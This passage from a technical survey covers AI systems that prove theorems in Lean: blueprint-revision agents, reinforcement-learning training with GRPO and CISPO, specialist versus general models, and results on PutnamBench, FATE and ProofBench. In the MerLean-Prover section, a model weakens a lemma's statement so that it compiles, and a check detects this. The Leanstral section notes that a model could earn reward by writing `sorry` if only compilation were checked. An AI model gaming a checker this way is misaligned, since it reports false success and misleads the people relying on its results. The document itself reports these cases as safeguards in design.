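3. **Diagnose the failures.** For each unproved lemma, the model writes a report that classifies the problem as a wrong statement or a proof that is too hard. The report covers what it tried, where it got stuck and how to fix the problem.
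4. **Rewrite the blueprint.** The model reads all the reports together. It can correct a statement, add lemmas, change dependencies or drop part of the plan. Finished proofs carry over if the statements they rely on have not changed. Then the next round begins.

Provers can work on the lemmas in parallel because each proof may assume the results it depends on before they have been proved. If one of those assumptions is false, the proofs that used it may be useless. *FormaTheoria* (2026) reports that running up to ten provers at once on Glauberman's Z* theorem, a result in group theory, cut the time from 51.4 hours to 12.3 but used 45.7% more tokens.

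Unlike Hilbert, Goedel-Architect does not check at the start that the lemmas imply the theorem. The theorem is another node in the graph, with its own `sorry`, and a copy of the model has to derive it from the lemmas. The first blueprint can therefore contain a gap that only shows up during proving.

Most first blueprints do not lead to a proof. On PutnamBench, 200 of the 672 problems were solved without revising the blueprint. After 16 rounds of revision, 508 (75.6%) were solved, so about three-fifths of the solved problems needed revision.

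### A lemma that was too hard

Putnam 1985 B1 asks how few nonzero coefficients a polynomial of degree five can have if its leading coefficient is 1 and it has five distinct integer roots. The answer is three, achieved for example by x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x, whose roots are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The hard part is proving that two or fewer is impossible.

Goedel-Architect's blueprint made that claim a single lemma. The model spent its whole budget on low-level rewriting and never got to the main argument. Its report classified the lemma as true but too hard, and laid out a proof by cases:

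- If every coefficient after the first is zero, the polynomial is x⁵, whose only root is 0.
- If the other term is ax^k with k at least 2, then x² divides the polynomial and 0 is a repeated root.
- If the polynomial is x⁵ + a, it has at most one integer root.
- If it is x⁵ + ax, it factors as x(x⁴ + a) and has at most three integer roots.

The next blueprint replaced the failed lemma with one lemma per case and a few supporting facts about degrees and coefficients. The model proved all of them in the following round, which completed the theorem.

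So the model had found the right argument on its first attempt but had no budget left to write it in Lean. Recording only that the attempt failed would have lost that argument.

### Lemmas that were false

The task in Putnam 1971 A6 is to prove that if n^c is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a nonnegative integer. Goedel-Architect proposed the lemma that if a function f from the natural numbers to the integers never decreases and satisfies f(mn) = f(m)f(n) for all m and n, then f(n) = n^k for some k.

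The function that is always zero is a counterexample. It satisfies both conditions but is not a power function, because every power function equals 1 at n = 1. The model proved in Lean that the lemma was false and reported that the missing assumption was f(1) = 1. The next blueprint included this assumption and rebuilt versions of the surrounding lemmas.

The corrected lemma is still not easy to prove. Setting f(n) = n^c in it gives the original theorem almost immediately, so the lemma contains most of the theorem's difficulty.

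Other false lemmas come from misreading Mathlib. For Putnam 1989 A6, the model stated that doubling a number adds a zero at the end of its list of binary digits. People write binary that way, but Mathlib lists the digits in the opposite order, so the zero goes at the front. A counterexample at n = 5 exposed the mistake, and the next blueprint corrected the other lemmas that had relied on it.

Lemmas are often false, although the 97% figure rests on the assumption that every lemma is true. Over 16 rounds, Goedel-Architect disproved at least one of its own lemmas on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, or 43%. The true share is probably higher, since the model also flagged some lemmas as possibly false but could not disprove them.

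A formal disproof is also better feedback than the truth check in Hilbert, where the general model judges whether a lemma is true without proving it. A wrong judgment could make Hilbert discard a true lemma or keep working on a false one. A disproof that Lean accepts establishes that the lemma is false, and often shows what to change.

Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment without this kind of feedback. They had GPT-5 Pro write a blueprint for a multivariable version of Taylor's theorem and used Aristotle, a separate prover, to fill the gaps. Aristotle returned little more than a list of the lemmas it had not proved. After GPT-5 Pro revised the blueprint, three lemmas remained unproved. A person then found that some statements were false because they used the wrong one of Mathlib's two notions of derivative, and corrected them by hand. The experiment covered only one theorem, but a counterexample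 could have revealed this type of error.

### Comparing designs on the same model

Hilbert and Goedel-Architect ran on different backbones (the language models that agents run on), so their published scores do not show which design is better. Chung and colleagues therefore ran several methods on the same backbone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For PutnamBench, they used a random sample of 200 problems.

| Method on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | miniF2F | 200 PutnamBench problems |
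|---|---|---|
| Writing the proof directly, 32 attempts | 67.6% | 6.5% |
| Single agent with Lean and Mathlib search, 32 attempts | 97.1% | 54.5% |
| Hilbert's procedure, one run | 83.6% | not tested |
| Hilbert's procedure with Goedel-Architect's lemma prover, one run | 84.4% | not tested |
| Goedel-Architect, one run | 99.2% | 76.0% |

Access to the compiler and a search engine gave the model its largest gain on PutnamBench, from 13 solved problems to 109, without a separate planning stage. Goedel-Architect then raised the total to 152.

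On miniF2F, Goedel-Architect solved only five more problems than the single agent. Most miniF2F problems are short enough that a blueprint adds little, as Baba and colleagues' theory would suggest.

One run of Goedel-Architect contains many attempts at many lemmas, so tokens are a fairer measure than the number of attempts, which appears to favour the single agent. On the PutnamBench sample, Goedel-Architect solved half of the problems with about 7 million tokens per problem. The single agent needed several times as many to reach a similar success rate, and its hardest problems took around 100 million.

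Hilbert's low score is harder to interpret. Giving it Goedel-Architect's lemma prover barely helped, so the gap probably comes from planning and revision. But Hilbert's original design pairs a strong general model with a trained Lean specialist, and here V4-Flash filled both roles. With its original models, Hilbert matched Goedel-Architect's 99.2%. The fairest conclusion is that Goedel-Architect's procedure works much better than Hilbert's with this particular cheap model. The comparison also comes from the Goedel-Architect paper itself and uses the easier of the two benchmarks.

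The comparison also does not show which part of the design matters most, because the experiment changed several parts together. Unlike Hilbert, Goedel-Architect has a shared graph, formal disproofs and written diagnoses.

### Starting from an informal proof

Goedel-Architect can also base its blueprint on an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical language. Chung and colleagues studied nine problems that the system solved only when given such a proof: two from miniF2F, three from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four from the 2025 Putnam competition. Without an informal proof, the system failed in all of its 4 to 12 runs on each problem. When it was given one written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, it solved each problem between one and four times in a similar number of runs.

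Both conditions used the same backbone, budgets and other settings. Chung and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck on these problems was working out the lemmas from the formal statement alone. V4-Flash could prove the lemmas once it had a good enough plan.

That seems right, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of planning in words from the benefit of help from another model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the mathematical solution as well as the outline. The nine problems are also only the ones the system solved. Even with informal proofs available, it failed on two of the IMO problems and one of the Putnam problems.

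Informal proofs from DeepSeek's own models also helped. Goedel-Architect's score on the full PutnamBench rose from 75.6% to 88.8% with these proofs and up to four attempts per problem. Some of that increase must come from the extra attempts.

### Other ways to find lemmas

*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) also revises a shared plan, but works through the lemmas one at a time. When a proof compiles, the system uses a separate model call to check that the code still proves the intended statement. If the proof doesn't compile, it uses further calls to assess whether the lemma is true and whether to split it. Depending on the results, the system either tries the proof again or changes the plan and works through it from the start.

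The plan for proving a theorem of Burnside about permutation groups grew from 6 statements to 12, then 21, then 32 before the proof was complete. One lemma compiled only because the model had weakened its statement, and the check detected this. MerLean-Prover solved 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, which are at the level of PhD qualifying exams, but one of the 10 was solved after the four-hour limit. The best published open-source system had solved 8.

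A plan can also come from a failed proof. *MechMath* (2026) describes a system that replaces the broken parts of a proof with `sorry` and treats each gap as a new goal. The splitting could go on forever, since any failed proof produces more gaps, so if a goal leads back to an identical goal, the system stops splitting and tries to prove it directly.

A lemma can help even if the final proof doesn't use it. To show that n² + an is even whenever a is odd, Baba and colleagues suggest looking first at n² + n and n² + 3n. Proving that these are even may show how to prove the general case.

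Most of these systems discard their lemmas after each theorem. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps a library of lemmas for reuse and alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, it tries to prove a set of training theorems and collects the intermediate results. In the "sleep" phase, it groups similar results, has a model propose a more general lemma for each group, proves the new lemmas and removes those it seldom uses. The library stays below 100 lemmas.

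With GPT-5.3-Codex as the backbone, DreamProver proved 104 of 154 unseen inequality problems, compared with 55 without a library. The quality of the library mattered a great deal, since a version that skipped both the grouping and the repeated cycles proved only 53. Each library covers a single field, and inequalities may suit the method unusually well because so many of them can be proved with the same few tricks.

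A system can also reuse lemmas within one project. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), a handful of lemmas support more than half of the 56 target theorems about a program. The system did each difficult induction once and then cited the result.

### When a plan gets in the way

Each lemma added to a plan is another statement the model can get wrong. If a model states each lemma correctly with probability 0.97, independently of the others, the chance that a plan contains no false lemma is 58% for 18 lemmas and 17% for 58.

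In one trial run on the Banach–Stone theorem, a result about spaces of continuous functions, MerLean-Prover's plan grew to 58 statements and the run took 17 hours. In eight later runs on the same theorem, the plans averaged 16 statements and every run finished within four and a half hours. Li and colleagues suspect that the 17-hour run used an approach that Mathlib supports poorly, so the prover kept adding lemmas to make up for it.

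Lemmas can also fail to fit together into a final proof. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrote their own working procedures, and a compact repair loop gave the best results. A version that planned lemmas first did worse because the lemmas often didn't match what the final proof needed. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) reports that an initial approach, in which a model wrote every definition and theorem statement in advance, did not work for anything longer than simple preprints or book chapters.

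*Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an application in which people and AI agents formalize mathematics together. The team built the software around blueprints but now considers them a bottleneck. They argue that, with current models, a separate blueprint takes work to maintain, goes out of date and restricts how agents divide up the problem. They also found that some of the system's structure existed only because the agents of early 2026 did not reliably finish long tasks, and they removed that structure first as models improved.

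This is a judgement from experience, and Asher and colleagues did not measure the effect of these changes. Results on PutnamBench offer some indirect support. AxProverBase, which runs Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple loop, scored 54.7%. That is close to the single-run score of 55.9% for Hilbert, a more elaborate system that used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But the criticism applies less to Goedel-Architect than it first appears to, because its blueprint is a Lean file that the model rewrites after every round of failures, while Fuse's is a separate document for people to read and review. Asher and colleagues would prefer a graph of Lean statements that agents change as they work, which is fairly close to Goedel-Architect's approach. They still favor splitting, and Fuse gives separate parts of a project to separate agents. They object to fixing the plan in advance, and Goedel-Architect's results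 support that objection, since most of the problems it solved needed at least one revision to the blueprint.

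## Training models to write Lean

Repair loops and blueprints work with any language model. Training a model further on Lean is another way to get more proofs. Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 in the usual three stages. In mid-training, a model that already handles ordinary language and code is trained on much more text from the target field. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked examples, which for Lean are proofs that the compiler has accepted. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own proofs, and its weights are adjusted according to whether Lean accepts each one.

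### Where the example proofs come from

A prover can generate many of its own examples. Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 by a method known as expert iteration:

1. The current model attempts problems that earlier versions failed to solve.
2. Lean checks the attempts.
3. The accepted proofs join the fine-tuning data.
4. Fine-tuning on the larger collection produces the next model, and the cycle repeats.

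These examples contain only Lean code. Ren and colleagues also wanted the model to reason in words before writing a proof, so they needed examples that paired the two. They took hard problems that their 7-billion-parameter prover could not solve whole, but whose lemmas it had proved separately. For each problem, they joined the lemma proofs into a complete proof and attached it to the larger model's written reasoning about how to split the problem. This produced only hundreds of examples, enough to start reinforcement learning.

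For Kimina-Prover, another specialist model from 2025, the process ran in the opposite direction. A general model took finished formal proofs and wrote reasoning that could have led to them.

Ren and colleagues also used the lemmas as practice problems. They turned each lemma into two theorems, one with the earlier lemmas as assumptions and one without. Both are easier than the original problem, so the model could learn from them before it could solve the harder ones.

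### The compiler as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a proof earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. For each round of training, Ren and colleagues drew 256 problems and had the model write 32 proofs of each. They used an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each proof against the others for the same theorem:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

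R is the proof's reward and A is its advantage. If four of the 32 proofs succeed, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If half succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a success counts for more when it is rare.

Training then makes the tokens of successful proofs more likely and those of failed proofs less likely. Here is one update for a toy model with a single adjustable number, θ. Suppose a theorem yields to induction and nothing else, and the model tries induction with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At the start p is 1/8, so θ is −1.95. Four proofs in the group of 32 use induction and succeed. Raising θ slightly increases the log-probability of induction at a rate of 1 − p and lowers that of the alternative at a rate of p, so the average push on θ is:

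(4 × 2.65 × 0.875 + 28 × 0.38 × 0.125) / 32 ≈ 0.33

A step size of 1 raises θ to −1.62, and the probability that the model tries induction rises from 12.5% to about 17%. A real update adjusts billions of weights in the same way.

Leanstral 1.5 was trained with CISPO, a variant of GRPO introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). The two algorithms differ when training makes several updates from one batch of proofs. Each update changes the model's token probabilities, so the algorithm weights each token by r, its current probability divided by the one it had when the model wrote the proof. Unlike CISPO, GRPO ignores a token in a successful proof once r passes a limit such as 1.2. A token whose probability has risen from 1% to 3% has r = 3, so GRPO leaves it out of the remaining updates. *MiniMax-M1* reports that this happened to words such as "Wait" and "Recheck", which are rare at first but often mark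 a change of direction in the reasoning.

CISPO keeps every token and caps its weight at some value c:

change in the weights ∝ min(r, c) × A × ∇ log p

Here p is the token's probability, and ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. If c is 1.2, the token with r = 3 still contributes, with a weight of 1.2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the cap introduces a small bias but makes updates steadier.

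In MiniMax's own test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched a strong GRPO variant in half as many training steps. The test used competition problems with numerical answers, so it is only indirect evidence about Lean. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also cites a comparison in which CISPO had the best eventual performance among recent methods.

Checking proofs also takes time. Ren and colleagues had to check 8,192 proofs in every round. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) limited Lean to 15 seconds per proof and counted any proof that took longer as a failure.

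### Proofs the model never finds

If all 32 proofs of a theorem fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. The toy model above would never learn about induction from a group in which it had not tried induction. If a model proves a theorem with probability 0.001 per attempt, a group of 32 contains a success about 3% of the time, and with probability 0.0001, about 0.3% of the time. Expert iteration has the same limitation because it keeps only the accepted proofs.

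So training mostly turns occasional successes into reliable ones. Over many rounds, it can still help a model prove harder theorems, because a model that has become good at one kind of step may start to find proofs that need two such steps. But the training problems can't be too hard for the model. Ren and colleagues kept only problems that were challenging for the fine-tuned model but that it could sometimes solve. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) also filters out problems on which every attempt failed, and suggests bringing them back with hints, such as a list of lemmas or the first part of a proof.

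Training can also give partial credit for failed proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* deducts 0.1 for a tactic that causes an error and 0.05 for one that is only partly valid. Two failed proofs can then score differently, so the model may still learn something from a group of failures. Leanabell-Prover-V2's developers tried detailed rewards of this kind but had not obtained good results. This may be partly because Lean's errors do not always identify the bad step, as in the Putnam example.

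### Two generations of specialists

The leading specialist models of 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, mainly wrote whole proofs. Chung and colleagues class all three as non-agentic, meaning that they take a statement and output a complete proof. They were trained the same way. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reinforcement learning, the model wrote its reasoning and a proof, up to 32,768 tokens in total, before Lean checked the proof. Goedel-Prover-V2 took a first step away from this approach because it could revise a proof after seeing the errors.

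Later models train with the tools they will use to prove theorems. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, describes large-scale reinforcement learning in which the model repeatedly calls Lean and other tools. LongCat-Flash-Prover, from Meituan, and Leanstral 1.5 followed in 2026. In this training, each attempt is a long session of edits, searches and compiler runs, with the reward at the end. The model can therefore learn when to look up a theorem and when to abandon an approach, as well as what Lean code looks like.

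Long sessions complicate the training update because an agent that fills its context window has to shorten its history. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which covers general agents, describes one solution. Each training example pairs the model's input at one step with what it did next, so the algorithm needs no record of whether earlier text was cut or rewritten.

Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88% of PutnamBench, compared with 13% for Goedel-Prover-V2. The gap can't be attributed entirely to the new training, because Seed-Prover's top setting also allows ten days on an Nvidia H20 processor for each problem.

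### Leanstral 1.5

Mistral released Leanstral 1.5 in July 2026 with open weights. It belongs to the Mistral Small 4 family of general models and learned to prove theorems in two environments.

In the multi-turn environment, the model is given a statement to prove or disprove. It submits a proof, reads the compiler's errors and tries again until it succeeds or uses up its budget. Allowing disproofs matters because a false statement would otherwise never produce a reward, and an agent that splits theorems into lemmas often has to recognise a false one.

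In the other environment, the model works much as a programmer does, editing files, running commands and querying Lean's language server for goals, errors and types. Its tasks include finishing partial proofs in an existing project and building the lemmas they need. A modified version of SafeVerify checks whether the target theorems are proved. This check must be strict because, if the reward depended only on whether the file compiled, the model could earn it by writing `sorry`.

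The model's context window holds 256,000 tokens, according to Mistral AI's model card, so longer sessions need compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier history. Mistral measured how much the extra length helps by giving the model eight attempts at each PutnamBench problem and changing the token limit per attempt:

| Token limit per attempt | Problems solved, of 672 | Share |
|---|---|---|
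| 50,000 | 44 | 6.5% |
| 200,000 | 244 | 36.3% |
| 1 million | 493 | 73.4% |
| 4 million | 587 | 87.4% |

At the lowest of these limits, Leanstral 1.5 does about as well as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which solved 49 of 658 problems with many more attempts. Nearly all of Leanstral's advantage over DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appears at higher limits. Raising the limit from 200,000 to 1 million tokens added 249 solved problems, but raising it from 1 million to 4 million added only 94. At the highest limit, eight attempts can use up to 32 million tokens on a single problem.

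One of Mistral's examples concerns AVL trees, data structures that rebalance themselves to keep lookups fast. Leanstral 1.5 proved that insertion and deletion in a real implementation take time at most proportional to the logarithm of the tree's size. The proof took 2.7 million tokens and 22 compactions.

Mistral also used Leanstral to look for bugs in 57 open-source repositories. Aeneas translated Rust code into Lean, and Leanstral generated properties that the code was likely meant to have. When four attempts to prove a property failed, Leanstral made four attempts to prove its negation. This flagged 47 violated properties, but only 11 pointed to genuine bugs, five of them previously unreported on GitHub. In many of the other 36 cases, the property presumably didn't match what the programmer intended, which a Lean proof can't detect.

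### FLTEval

FLTEval, Mistral's own benchmark, is closer to ordinary work on a large project than competition problems are, since those come with fixed statements and seldom need anything outside Mathlib. It consists of pull requests, or proposed changes, from the Lean project on Fermat's Last Theorem that Buzzard leads. According to Mistral AI, the model has to complete all the proofs in each pull request and correctly define any new mathematical concepts.

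| Model | Attempts | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Leanstral (March 2026) | 1 | 21.9 | $18 |
| First Leanstral | 8 | 31.0 | $145 |
| First Leanstral | 16 | 31.9 | $290 |
| Leanstral 1.5 (July 2026) | 1 | 28.9 | – |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 8 | 43.2 | about a seventh of Opus's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not stated | 23.7 | $549 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not stated | 39.6 | $1,650 |

All of these figures come from Mistral. (Its July announcement lists the first Leanstral's score of 31.9 under eight attempts, but its March table lists it under sixteen.) Leanstral 1.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 at a seventh of the cost, but it had eight attempts. Opus probably had one, since the March table gives the number of attempts only for Leanstral. If so, Opus would be ahead by 39.6 to 28.9 with one attempt each.

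Comparing eight cheap attempts with one expensive attempt is reasonable if the goal is to save money, because Lean can check which proofs work. But Lean can't check whether a definition is the right one, so someone using eight attempts on a real pull request might still have to read several of them. Opus 4.6 is also no longer a frontier model, as Anthropic has since released several stronger ones, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.2.

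### Why specialists age

A model's knowledge of Lean stops at the version it trained on. Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with Lean 4.9.0, and Lean has since reached 4.36. Mathlib changes too, so a theorem the model learned may now have a different name or form. Researchers can avoid the problem by running their experiments on an old version of Lean. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* still used a pre-release of 4.9.0 in June 2026. People contributing to a current project can't do this. Requena and colleagues say specialist models may quickly lose their practical value, partly because new releases come so fast.

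Tools reduce this problem. Mistral asked the first Leanstral about a script that no longer compiled in Lean 4.29, a version absent from the model's training. The model wrote test code to reproduce the failure, traced it to a definition that Lean would no longer unfold automatically, and proposed a one-word fix. Developers may also replace a specialist model before Lean's changes become a problem. The first Leanstral appeared on March 16 and was retired on June 30, according to Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026) page.

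The 2025 specialists were also weak at advanced algebra and category theory, because they had trained so heavily on competition problems. FATE is a series of algebra benchmarks at three levels. With 64 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 62.7% of the easiest set, 3% of the graduate-level set (FATE-H) and none of the hardest (FATE-X). Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover also solved none of FATE-X. On LeanCat, a category theory benchmark, the three specialists scored between 2% and 9% with 32 attempts per problem.

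AxProverBase, running Claude Opus 4.5, scored 66% on FATE-H, 24% on FATE-X and 59% on LeanCat. Much of that lead came from the repair loop. Without the loop, Opus 4.5 solved only 12% of LeanCat in four attempts, not far above DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 9%. Newer specialist models do much better on advanced algebra. Leanstral 1.5 scored 87% on FATE-H and 34% on FATE-X. Poor transfer seems to be a problem with models trained to write competition proofs in one go, more than with Lean training in general.

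Specialist models can still struggle inside a real project, where a proof may depend on definitions from much earlier in the file. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) found that its specialist model gained nothing from a context longer than 8,192 tokens, and paired it with a general model.

### The case for general models

A general model needs no separate Lean training, and it improves whenever its developer releases a new version. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which use more computation tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. The paper's harness, also called h1, lets a model edit a Lean file in small steps, compiles every edit, offers optional search tools and leaves the planning to the model.

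In h1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 43 of the 100 FATE-X problems and 598 PutnamBench problems, compared with Leanstral 1.5's published 34 and 587. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the FATE-X problems. So models without special Lean training can also turn a larger budget into more proofs.

The V4-Flash comparison is close, and it doesn't isolate the effect of training. The two models ran in different harnesses with different budgets, and V4-Flash uses about twice as many parameters per token. Running both in h1 under the same spending limit would be a better test. General models have also presumably read plenty of Lean during their ordinary training, so the comparison is about the value of adding a dedicated Lean stage, not the value of knowing Lean at all.

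General models can have outdated knowledge too, as Gemini's invalid imports showed. Moalla and colleagues found that 42.2% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped at an invalid import. Their own file imports all of Mathlib, which rules out this error. With the same $20 limit per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems in h1 and 18 in AxProverBase. Other parts of the harness also changed, but the result suggests that better software can make up for much of what a general model gets wrong about Lean.

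Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote mostly on its own in 11 days, is probably the strongest example of what general models can do.

Proofs about programs show a similar shift within a few months. In March, *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) presented an 8-billion-parameter specialist model that beat the frontier models it was compared with. Most of its skill came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added only a modest improvement. The model solved 130 of the 189 tasks in Verina, a benchmark of program proofs. In October, *Maestro* (2026) reported that general models working together in its system solved all 189, though it notes that the systems it lists used different models and budgets.

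## Success rates on short proofs

Most published scores are for self-contained theorems, whose statements fit in a few lines and whose proofs need little beyond Mathlib. The proofs can still be long. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph's proofs of PutnamBench problems average 924 lines and range from 7 to 7,598. The best systems of late 2026 prove nearly all theorems of this kind.

miniF2F no longer separates the leading provers. In 2025 Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 92.6% of its test set with 1,024 attempts per problem, and ByteDance's first Seed-Prover solved all but one of the 244 problems. Goedel-Architect missed only two in its standard run in June 2026, and Chung and colleagues solved those with the help of informal proofs. In July Mistral AI reported that Leanstral 1.5 had solved every problem in both the validation set and the test set.

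### PutnamBench, from one problem to 672

PutnamBench was also fully solved, in about two years. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced it on the Lean community's forum in July 2024, the methods tested had together proved one of its 640 Lean problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 led in 2025 with about 13%. According to Logical Intelligence, by December 22, 2025, Aleph had proved 637 of 672 problems, and the best earlier entry on the leaderboard had proved 462 of 660. Two weeks later Aleph's total was 668. The last four problems were not proved until August 25, 2026.

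Others have since caught up. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists five leaderboard entries with a full score as of November 13. One of them, from NEAR AI, runs on DeepSeek V4, which has open weights. The paper's own system, EUREKA, a public proving service that runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved 670.

The five full scores were earned under different conditions. For problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, the leaderboard has separate tracks for systems that are given the answer and systems that have to find it. Only Midas Prover earned its full score on the track where systems have to find the answer. NEAR AI repaired two of the Lean statements before proving them. Another entry, Mistral Prover, reached 97.9% with informal proofs supplied.

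| System | Date | Backbone | Effort allowed per problem | PutnamBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2025 | its own 32-billion-parameter model | 184 attempts | 13.0% |
| Hilbert | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 | 1,840 attempts | 70.0% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | its own model | ten days on an H20 processor | 87.9% |
| Aleph | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | repeated runs, costing up to $1,012 | 99.4% |
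| AxProverBase | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | one run of 50 rounds | 54.7% |
| Goedel-Architect | June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | one blueprint, revised up to 16 times | 75.6% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | July 2026 | its own model | eight attempts of up to 4 million tokens | 87.4% |
| Aleph | August 2026 | – | repeated runs, costing up to $1,469 | 100% |
| EUREKA, first run | November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | one run of up to 10,000 turns | 85.7% |
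| EUREKA, with restarts | November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | further runs from saved work | 99.7% |

The scores in this table depend on how much each system was allowed to do, so the table is not a ranking. EUREKA's two scores are 14 points apart, and the only difference between the runs is whether it could restart. Leanstral 1.5 scores well above Goedel-Architect with a limit of 4 million tokens per attempt, but would score just below it with a limit of 1 million. The units also can't be converted into each other. A round of AxProverBase produces a complete draft of the proof, while a turn of EUREKA may only read a file. In a January 2026 forum thread with Xue and Zhu (2026), one participant said that once a model can call the compiler itself, the k in pass@k is "not really a well-defined number anymore".

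Percentages can be misleading when comparing models. Seed-Prover 1.5's success rate of 87.9% is higher than Leanstral 1.5's 87.4%, but Mistral AI counts seven more solved problems for Leanstral. The Seed-Prover figure probably uses the older total of 660 problems.

A system that scores near 100% can still take hours to find a proof. EUREKA proved a quarter of the PutnamBench problems within 30 minutes each. Its median solved problem took 59 minutes, and the slowest 1% took more than nine hours. Aleph's slowest proof took 69 hours, and one of its proofs needed 37,061 calls to Lean.

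### Faulty statements

Tsoukalas warned at the launch that PutnamBench was probably imperfect and asked the community to help fix mistakes. While solving 668 problems, Aleph found counterexamples to 15 of the formal statements, according to Logical Intelligence. By August it had corrected 28 statements, about 4% of the benchmark. Aleph could also read the English problems, so it could detect formal statements that didn't match them, as well as ones that were false. People checked each correction, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all 28.

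Fifteen of the 672 statements in the set were false and so had no proof, which means no system could have scored above 657, or 97.8%. Older systems therefore lost a few points, far too few to explain the rise from 13%.

Errors that make a theorem easier are harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to recheck a statement once the prover succeeds. This is the main worry with miniF2F, where more than half of the formal statements differed from the original competition problems. A full score shows that every statement in the version used has a proof, but some of those statements may be easier than the originals.

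Benchmarks of program proofs also contain false statements. EUREKA disproved one of Verina's 189 statements, which lacks a necessary assumption, and nine of the 600 in another collection, NTP4VC. Any system with a full score on Verina must also have disproved that statement or proved a corrected version.

### Graduate algebra

Scores on the FATE algebra benchmarks, which are further from competition mathematics, have risen just as fast.

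In early 2026, Requena and colleagues reported that a single run of AxProverBase solved 98% of FATE-M, the easiest level of the FATE benchmark. On the graduate-level FATE-H, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 80%, and Leanstral 1.5 later raised the best published score to 87%.

Models took longer to solve the PhD-level problems in FATE-X. In July 2026, Mistral AI called Leanstral 1.5's 34 solved problems a new state of the art, but Seed-Prover 1.5 had already solved 33, and a lead of one problem means very little. GPT-5.6 Sol soon solved 90 in the h1 harness. Models thus went from solving none of FATE-X to solving nearly all of it in little more than a year, and most of the final gain came from a general model with no special Lean training.

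### ProofBench

ProofBench's test problems are private, while those in PutnamBench and FATE are public and so can end up in training data. ProofBench grew out of a benchmark that *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) described in March. Six experienced Lean users chose 200 problems from qualifying exams and textbooks, in fields such as analysis, probability, algebraic geometry and logic. At least one other person reviewed each problem to guard against faulty statements. One sample problem is to find a bounded continuous function on the positive reals that tends to zero but is not in L^p for any p > 0, meaning that no positive power of its absolute value has a finite integral.

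The model gets the problem in English and in Lean, along with tools for searching Mathlib and running Lean code. It has 40 turns and can submit only once. In March, Claude Opus 4.5 proved the most problems, 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5%.

The evaluation company Vals AI now runs the benchmark with 100 public problems and 100 private ones, and ranks models on the private set. These are some of the scores on Vals AI's *ProofBench* page as of October 29, 2026:

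| Model or system | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Aleph | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5 | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% |
| Aristotle | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 16% |

Vals AI warns against comparing these scores with those from earlier versions, so the March figures can't serve as a baseline. The table itself shows how quickly models have improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, scored 26%, while its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 99% on the same problems with the same tools.

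ProofBench no longer separates the strongest models, but it can still roughly rank the others. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, notes that each model appears only once, at a reasoning setting that Vals AI chose. With 100 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 54% and the earlier V4 Flash at 56% are effectively tied.

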